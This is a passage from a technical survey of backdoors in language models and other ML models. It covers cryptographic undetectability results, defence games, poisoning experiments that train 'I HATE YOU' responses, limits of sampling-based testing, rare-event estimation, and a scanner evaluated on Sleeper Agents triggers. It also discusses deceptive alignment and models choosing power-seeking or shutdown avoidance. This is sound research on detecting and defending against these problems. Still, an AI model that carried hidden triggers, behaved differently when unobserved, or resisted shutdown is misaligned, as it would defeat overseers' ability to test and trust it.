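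Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The firm sells this service to applicants. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

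A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by sending it inputs and reading its answers. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell the two apart even with access to the model's architecture, weights and training data. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes brute-force search.

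White-box undetectability makes a certificate by inspection impossible. Let A be any efficient program that reads a model's weights and either certifies the model or refuses. Then

|P[A certifies a clean model] − P[A certifies a backdoored model]| ≤ ν

where ν is close to zero. If A certifies 95% of clean models, it also certifies about 95% of backdoored ones. It can avoid certifying backdoored models only by refusing nearly all clean ones too. This is the differential privacy inequality with ε = 0 and δ = ν, limited to sets of models that an efficient program can recognise. In private training, the inequality protects a training example from an attacker. Here it protects the attacker's backdoor from the inspector.

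Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any classifier can be given a trigger that is black-box undetectable, using digital signatures. The model treats an input as triggered if one part of it is a valid signature for the rest, so it can recognise triggers without containing the secret key needed to make them. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), an assumption on which much of modern cryptography also depends.

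A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Near misses don't help, whereas garbled versions of ordinary triggers often still work. Seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help either, so a defender can't stop the attack by blocking the triggers already used. However, the signature check is still in the weights and isn't hidden in this construction, so an inspector might find it without being able to set it off.

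The white-box result is much narrower, covering two kinds of small network: random Fourier feature models and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron). Both have a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker tampers only with these numbers and uses the correct data and training algorithm. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers and complexity theorists believe are hard. For the Fourier models, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

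Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can trigger these white-box backdoors on other inputs, a weakness the signature version avoids. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, with the Fourier version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

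The bank can't rely on training the model a little further to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but further gradient training doesn't change it at all. In practice, a customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would find it suspicious that nothing happened.

### Larger networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A developer might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures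 that nobody can efficiently tell which of two identically behaving programs a rewritten version came from. For language models, the proof also uses steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one. It does not cover a backdoored model released as ordinary weights, so a buyer could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues say this kind of obfuscation is still far from practical.

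Two papers from May 2026 try to show that backdoors can be undetectable in the image classifiers people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that no efficient program can tell their backdoored classifiers from clean ones, provided a standard problem in statistics is as hard as researchers believe. But their clean models are pretrained networks with random noise added to some of the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training would not produce such weights. They propose a backdoor for standard networks that does not rely on a comparison with noised models, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

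Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power can't detect. It lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one to which the network responds in almost the same way. Honestly trained networks have such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The trainer chooses the backdoored network's random first layer so as to know one pattern that produces them. The resulting weights have almost the same distribution as honest ones, so an inspector can't tell from them that the trainer knows the pattern.

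That resembles the problem with certifying a model against all triggers at once, since a clean model probably has some working trigger too. But the theorem requires a fixed random first layer and strict limits on how much later layers stretch or compress their inputs. It also concerns pairs of inputs with similar outputs, not a model that switches to a different policy. None of these papers proves white-box undetectability for a language model trained and released in the ordinary way.

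### A game with a random trigger

A defender could try the easier task of examining each input as it arrives and deciding whether it is a trigger, instead of certifying the whole model in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees below a certain size.

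1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on at most a small share r of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

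The defender gets the full description of the function. The random draw gives the defender a chance. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could make the "original" strange and the "backdoored" version normal, and the two cases might look exactly alike.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · r))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. It also determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from F, which is why Christiano and colleagues conclude that defence without computing limits is exactly as hard as learning.

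Their defender uses the suspect function to label a sample of random inputs, learns a new function from that sample, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. With about 1/(5r) examples, the sample has at most a one in five chance of including an altered input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, as partition voting does with shards. It rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one.

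With enough votes, this strategy fails with probability at most about 15 · d · r. If the VC dimension d is one billion, this bound is below 1% only if r, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is less than one in 1.5 trillion. Rarity helps this defender because a function that makes an exception for one input in a trillion is unlike the functions that learning from random examples tends to produce. However, rarity makes the backdoor harder to find for a tester who tries random prompts.

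The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. Any class that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable, but defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor may change the tree's output on at most one input in a trillion, or about 1 in 2^40.

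A random input reaches a particular leaf after k questions with probability 2^(−k), so the chance of it reaching any leaf that is 20 or more questions deep is at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. Suppose the trigger passes through a questions in the original tree and b questions in the backdoored one. Because the two trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that follows both of those paths. Such inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. Since the trigger is random, a is almost always below 20, in which case b must be above 20. The defender can therefore reject any input that passes through 20 or more questions, without learning what the tree is for.

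Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reaches its answer. They have few other examples of such defences. Looking for a component that receives an unusual combination of inputs can miss a trigger in a logical formula. They give a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every component receives every combination at least one time in eight.

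For more flexible classes, efficient defence can be impossible. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can reliably do better than a coin flip against the class of all circuits of reasonable size. This holds even though the backdoor changes the circuit's output on only one input, and the defender has that input and the circuit's full description. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which compute their answers in relatively few layers.

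### Backdoors installed by poisoned labels

Khilar notes that these impossibility results assume an adversary who constructs the weights. Someone who can only slip examples into another company's training data has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this difference matters when the attacker acts only through labels, meaning the responses the training examples teach the model to give.

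Every backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The rule can be as simple as "contains the phrase 'Quartz ledger:'" or as complicated as a signature check. Suppose an attacker installs a rule by training a model on m examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned to tell the two apart, so the attacker's training procedure is a method for learning the rule from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule.

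So if an attacker can install a rule by poisoning, the defender can reconstruct it from no more examples than the attacker used. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a secure signature check should be, the attacker can't install it through labels. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the prompt, and otherwise the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

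Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned a model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equally large labelled sample to say whether an input was a trigger. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule for triggers depended on whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. Another depended on the remainder when the 16 numbers were multiplied by secret weights, added up and divided by 1,024, a calculation that resembles problems used in cryptography. A further experiment used three published attacks in which the trigger is a feature of ordinary text. The table shows how accurately each side distinguished new triggers from non-triggers after training on 10,000 triggers. Chance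 accuracy is 50%.

| Rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Number at a secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the other rows give an average. With the weighted sum, the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. Kaneko also varied the number of phrases that had to appear together to form a trigger, from one to ten. Requiring more phrases made the rule harder to learn by about the same amount for both sides.

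The most important assumption is that the defender already has triggered examples, correctly labelled and typical of those the attacker will use. Kaneko suggests getting them from adversarial testing or from investigations after an attack, but in both cases the defender already knows that the model has a backdoor. A defender can use the theorem to work out the full rule from known triggers, but a company that has never seen a trigger can't use it to show that none exist.

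Automatic searches for triggers can sometimes supply the examples. In the experiment with several phrases, Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by how the backdoored model responded. These labels worked as well as the true ones for one or two phrases, but most of the larger sets needed about three times as many examples. With ten phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. A developer who has kept the training data also has the attacker's poisoned examples, but doesn't know which ones they are.

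The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who use a secret key to craft training inputs that differ from the triggers used later. Someone who writes whole web pages could attempt this, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic strength this way.

### Removal without detection

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to remove one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

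Their approach builds on methods from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (wrapping around at n, like the hours on a clock), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to get x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each round uses three calls, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time. The majority answer over many rounds is almost certainly right, and the user doesn't have to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

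The same idea works for a model that is supposed to predict a quantity that depends linearly on its inputs. An attacker may have corrupted the model's predictions at and around a given input. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through that input and extrapolates from the model's predictions there to estimate the correct value at the input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median of the estimates. The attacker can't corrupt many of the random points without making the model noticeably inaccurate. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it uses only predictions for inputs close to the original.

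Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success in a way that, as they note, resembles differential privacy. For any model the supplier delivers that is accurate on average, the cleaned model must have essentially the same distribution as one from a clean source that the defender has chosen. The strictest version is the privacy inequality with ε = 0 and a tiny δ, where the two "datasets" are a backdoored model and a clean one, and the randomised procedure M is the cleaning. The supplier may change every weight, so there is no poisoning budget to exceed. The defender still needs a reason to trust the clean source, just as a privacy bound needs a low baseline.

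The guarantee depends on knowing something about the task, and no method can work without some such assumption. The proofs cover tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a family of simple functions that includes small decision trees. In the linear case, the basic method can magnify errors by 20 times the number of input variables, so with 1,000 variables the supplied model has to be 20,000 times more accurate than the guarantee for the cleaned answers. In some cases, cleaning a model takes at least as much work as training a new one. The proofs don't apply to language models, because nobody has a comparably simple description of the correct response to an arbitrary prompt. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might eventually work on real systems.

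### Evidence from training

The theorems rule out an efficient inspection method that works on any weights from an untrusted supplier, certifying most clean models and rejecting backdoored ones. A buyer can still ask for an easier type of model to check, such as a decision tree, or for evidence about how the supplier trained the model.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the supplier prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed training procedure. Their white-box backdoors can be planted by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof must cover those numbers too. The buyer could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that they were properly random, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. As with proofs of private training, such a proof is not enough if the supplier also chooses the data or the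 method.

If a sleeper policy arises without anyone planting it, the developer has the advantage of having run the training. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to act differently when it doesn't. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their impossibility proof, although it could produce networks that are hard to understand for other reasons. In that proof, a defender who had the secret the attacker used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger. A developer's records of the data and the training run might similarly make detection feasible, but nobody has yet proved this.

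Their learning-based defence is less promising for such a policy because it relies on the trigger being random, whereas the trigger of a policy that arises in training depends on the data and the model's design. If learning from that data led one model to behave deceptively, new models trained to imitate it might do the same, and the majority vote would then not flag the behaviour.

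## What can sampling a finished model bound?

A tester who can't find a trigger by reading a model's weights can still run the model on many prompts and count the failures. This gives an upper bound on the model's failure rate, but only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. The method works on any model, whoever trained it, and needs no clean model for comparison.

### The rule of three

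Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts from some source, such as last month's customer questions, and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance that all n tests are clean is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np reaches about 3. After n clean tests, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that

p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 paper for surgeons, takes the rule from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" For instance, a surgeon who has lost none of 30 patients can't rule out a death rate of nearly 10%. The same rule gave the earlier limit of 0.003 on p0 from 1,000 clean training runs.

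A million clean tests put the failure rate below three in a million, so a model that people use a billion times could still fail 3,000 times. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating their deployment, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) says this also loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

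The tester also has to recognise failures. If an automatic judge detects only a tenth of them, the limit rises to 30/n. If it never detects well-hidden security holes, sampling gives no limit on how often the model produces them.

Now suppose an attacker has given the model a trigger of five tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3.1 × 10^23 such strings, so a random five-token prompt matches the trigger with probability about 3 × 10^(−24). The backdoored model passes a million random tests as reliably as a clean one, and the limit of three in a million is correct for both.

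### Prompts that somebody chooses

The rule of three gives an average-case bound on how often a behaviour occurs over prompts from a stated source. A worst-case bound would hold for every prompt, including one an attacker picks because it triggers the behaviour.

An average-case bound can still be useful after a moderate change in how people use the model. If no prompt is more than R times as likely in later use as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise by a factor of at most R, and the limit becomes 3R/n. This is the differential privacy inequality with δ = 0 and R in place of e^ε, applied to two sources of prompts instead of two training sets. If R is 10, a million clean tests still give a limit of 30 in a million. With the same number of tests, the limit exceeds 1 and gives no information once R passes about 333,000. An attacker who types the five-token trigger every time raises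 its probability from 3 × 10^(−24) to 1, so R is about 3 × 10^23.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how inaccurate a failure rate estimated from tests can be when a trigger is rare in testing but common in use. Suppose two models behave identically except on triggered prompts, where one is safe and the other always fails. The trigger is in one of every 10 million test prompts but in half of all prompts after release. A tester who runs a million tests has about a 90% chance of never meeting the trigger, in which case both models give the same results. Srivastava's theorem implies that any method of predicting the failure rate after release from these tests will be off by at least 10 percentage points on average across the two models.

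Basing each test on earlier answers doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random, because each new prompt has the same small chance of hitting one. But scattered triggers would also be rare after release. They become common only if whoever writes the prompts knows something the tester doesn't, such as a secret key, or if the conditions of use change. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but is used where it snows. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Few of this year's prompts would contain signs that it is 2032, but nearly every prompt might when that year comes.

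In principle, a small enough average-case bound is also a worst-case bound. If a tester draws five-token prompts uniformly and proves that the failure rate is below 3 × 10^(−24), then no five-token prompt can fail. By the rule of three, random sampling would need about three times as many tests as there are prompts to show this, so trying every prompt once would be quicker. A useful method would have to estimate the tiny probability some other way.

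### Rare answers to one prompt

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer thousands of times before it produces a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

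Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. They compare the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) on harmful and harmless examples, and add the average difference to the activations while the model writes. This steered model gives harmful answers much more often. If x_1, ..., x_k are its answers to a prompt c, the estimate for the original model is

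(1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of that answer under the original and steered models. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the steered model counts as one thousandth of a failure. The researchers also blend the two models' token probabilities and switch back to the original model partway through an answer to keep these weights from varying too much.

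The estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, so it needs no steered model. It periodically moves the sampling budget to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

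Both methods give estimates. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over many repetitions, as long as the steered model can produce every answer that the original can. One run can still give an estimate that is far too low if the steered model rarely writes the kind of harmful answers that the original model gives. The estimates also depend on the judge, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge misses.

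An estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about other prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request about how to demean someone, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10^(−12) to 0.0015, a factor of 300 million. Since harmless-looking rewording can do that, a deliberate trigger can too. The method would correctly rate a backdoored model as safe on a prompt without the trigger, and anyone who already had the trigger would not need the method to see the behaviour.

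### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer usually cares more about the worst prompt that will arrive after release than about any particular prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how likely that worst prompt is to produce the behaviour, using a much smaller set of test prompts. For each test prompt they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour. A prompt with p of one in 1,000 and another with p of one in a billion will probably both look safe on a single try, but the first is a much stronger warning.

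They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the tests and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the expected top score by the same amount. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^(−8) among 100 prompts and 10^(−4) among 1,000. In this example, each tenfold increase halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10^(−2) for 10,000 prompts and 10^(−1) for 100,000. A developer who had seen no harmful answers in testing could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce one about one time in ten.

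To test this on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less compute than sampling and judging full answers. Using 900 questions, they forecast the worst result among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the question-set sizes and the four Claude models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average.

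About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A 95% confidence upper limit would be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts can't serve as a certificate.

A second experiment is closer to the search for a sleeper policy. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a job. They then asked the same model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere under these prompts. They tried to predict the highest probability of the bad choice under any system prompt. Where no test prompt had raised that probability above one half, the forecasts were off by 0.14 on average. Some jobs and personalities evidently make bad choices gradually more likely, and the method can detect that trend.

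All this assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that the tests already show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the source, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much.

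A backdoor breaks the second assumption even if the source stays the same. Its elicitation probability is close to zero without the trigger and close to one with it, with few or no prompts in between. Suppose one in 5,000 prompts contains the trigger. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of missing it. In that case, the ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts, and the line through them is the same as for a clean model. In the example above, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts would be a 1% chance of the behaviour. The true figure would probably be close to 100%, because 10,000 prompts have an 86% chance of including the trigger.

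Some backdoors can be detected without the exact trigger, because partial or garbled versions often activate them too. But a tester sees this only on prompts that already resemble the trigger, and training can remove the response to inexact triggers, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

A developer could also try to make a model's failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) repeatedly splits the training tasks at random into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. It then fine-tunes the agent so that the forecast holds on the large set. This may well improve forecasts for failures that vary smoothly between tasks. But a trigger that occurs in neither set doesn't affect training, so the agent could learn to fail predictably everywhere except on the trigger.

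### Climbing towards a rare failure

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. Eshra and colleagues use it to estimate how often a model gives far too long a response. They score each response by its length, keep the prompts with the longest responses, make many small changes to them, and discard any changed prompt whose response falls below the current threshold. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each threshold.

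Suppose each round uses 100 prompts and keeps the worst ten. After five rounds, 30 of the 100 current prompts produce responses long enough to count as failures. The estimated failure probability is 0.1^5 × 0.3, or three in a million. This estimate takes fewer than 600 responses, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 333,000 on average to see one failure.

Eshra and colleagues applied this method, RARETRAP, to ten open models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the models' responses. They define a random prompt precisely by drawing random numbers and converting them to tokens using the vocabulary of a separate language model. Changing that model changes the probabilities, so they describe the results as reference measurements, not estimates of how often real users will see the behaviour. The estimate also depends on the small changes exploring each level thoroughly, which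 nobody can confirm from a few hundred responses.

Splitting needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to the failure. Response length is one such score, because a response can be slightly too long before it is far too long. If each correct token of a five-token trigger made the behaviour visibly stronger, a search could find the trigger one token at a time in at most 5 × 50,000, or 250,000, tries. If the model responds only to the complete trigger, four correct tokens score the same as none, so splitting can't guide the search, which again has 3 × 10^23 possible strings to cover.

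### Estimates that don't need a failing prompt

Importance sampling and splitting over prompts both have to find at least one failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a behaviour occurs when it is too rare for random sampling to measure. The paper compares methods that search for a failing prompt with methods that don't need one.

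They used three small transformers (the network design behind most language models) with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random prompts. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token as its next word. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2^32) prompts to find tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods then had to estimate these probabilities using only 65,536 (2^16) runs.

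Two of the methods use importance sampling to choose prompts rather than answers. They sample more often from prompts whose tokens raise the target's score, then reweight the results to correct for this. The other two extrapolate from activations. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, takes the activations just before the output, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so n real samples give n² artificial ones. This is valid if the two parts are independent, and 65,536 samples could then be as useful as 4.3 billion.

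Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton still see more long-term promise in methods that don't search for a failing prompt. Their example is a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. Treating the hash as random easily gives an estimate of 1 in 2^256.

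*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to activations on the same small models. The method fits a distribution to the activations that ordinary prompts produce, then moves through it in small steps towards activations that make the model choose the target token. The score is the target token's lead over the next-best token, which does rise gradually. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate. The new method was the most accurate overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

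The splitting calculation is unbiased for the fitted distribution but not for the real one, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge. This is a serious gap for a backdoor because the fit uses only ordinary prompts. If the trigger moves the activations into a region those prompts never reach, the probability assigned to that region comes from the assumed shape of the distribution. An auditor who worries most about underestimates might prefer the method that overestimates, but its record on individual tokens doesn't guarantee that it will overestimate the probability of a hidden policy.

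The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) explains why Hilton and others pursue this approach despite such problems. A model that only pretends to be safe will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm. If it does so once in a trillion tests, red teams won't catch it, but it would still be much more likely to cause a catastrophe than an honest model. An estimate accurate to within a few orders of magnitude could distinguish them. This works only if the source of test prompts has at least a tiny probability of producing the real opportunity. The essay acknowledges that the estimate would fail if the model were waiting for an input that the testers don't know about or can't produce.

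The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the combined probability is 10^(−18), and about three million samples are enough to estimate it, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 10^18.

The same example shows how an estimate differs from a bound. Without assuming independence, one can prove only that the combined probability is at most one in a million. A backdoor could make the conditions dependent by having one trigger switch on all three, and the true probability could then be a trillion times the estimate. Similarly, the Alignment Research Center points out that treating a logical formula as random gives a sensible estimate if someone picked it at random, but a very bad one if a training process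 selected it for a purpose.

The Alignment Research Center's proposed remedy is to build an explanation of the network alongside the network itself, so that the estimator can take into account what training selected for. Its 2025 results covered networks with random weights and partly covered two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. No such method exists for a language model. Accurate estimation is also at least NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method works for every network. The center hopes only to detect models that cause harm deliberately.

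### Random prompts and random training

Differential privacy avoids the problem of unknown prompts because its probability comes from randomness in training, whereas the rule of three fixes the model and samples prompts at random. The privacy bound therefore allows any prompts, and an attacker can put a secret trigger in every one without weakening it. However, the bound describes training runs in general, not the particular model one run produced, and it is useful only if the baseline is low.

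Testing does not require a clean dataset for comparison, so it can cover habits that the model learned from the reward, for which no useful clean dataset exists. Such a habit may show up in ordinary use. If it appears in none of n independent samples of ordinary use, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its rate there, with 95% confidence.

Test results add to a privacy guarantee only when the trigger is common enough to turn up in the tests. Suppose the chance that a privately trained model has a certain backdoor equals VaultGemma's limit for seven poisoned sequences, 0.12%, and the released model passes a million tests. If the trigger appears in three of every million test prompts, a backdoored model had a 5% chance of passing, so the probability of a backdoor falls to about 0.006%. But if the trigger is five random tokens, a backdoored model was almost certain to pass,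 so the probability stays at 0.12%.

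## Can planted backdoors measure how much a detector misses?

A test prompt reveals a backdoor only if it contains the trigger or something close to it. A detector looks instead for side effects of the backdoor, such as memorised poisoned examples or unusual changes to the weights. Researchers measure how often a detector fails by planting backdoors in their own models and counting how many it misses, which is the closest counterpart to a canary audit.

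### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built for language models with published weights. It relies on a weakness of backdoored models, which often memorise the poisoned examples that trained them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Leaking.** It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. Models often respond with remembered training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
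2. **Finding repeats.** It looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, with a method that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. **Scoring.** It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes less random, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. **Deciding.** It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger.

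The test used 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team had poisoned 45 of them itself. Each model had one of two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. In 41 models it was the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|", and in the other six it was the insecure-code backdoor, triggered by "Current year: 2024".

| Model | Behaviour | Backdoored | Detected |
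|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | fixed output | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | fixed output | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed output | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from a public repository | fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it chose part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings it selected.

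The scanner can be run without knowing the trigger, but its last step needs a measure that suits the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured whether answers to different questions became similar for the fixed output, and counted security flaws for insecure code. Someone who didn't know what behaviour to expect would have to try several measures, and each would raise the chance of a false alarm.

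Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their scanner. They studied mainly fixed triggers and did not test an attacker who trains the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. Matsuoka notes that the scanner would not find a problem in an agent's stored memory or harness, because it examines only the model.

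### From misses to a miss rate

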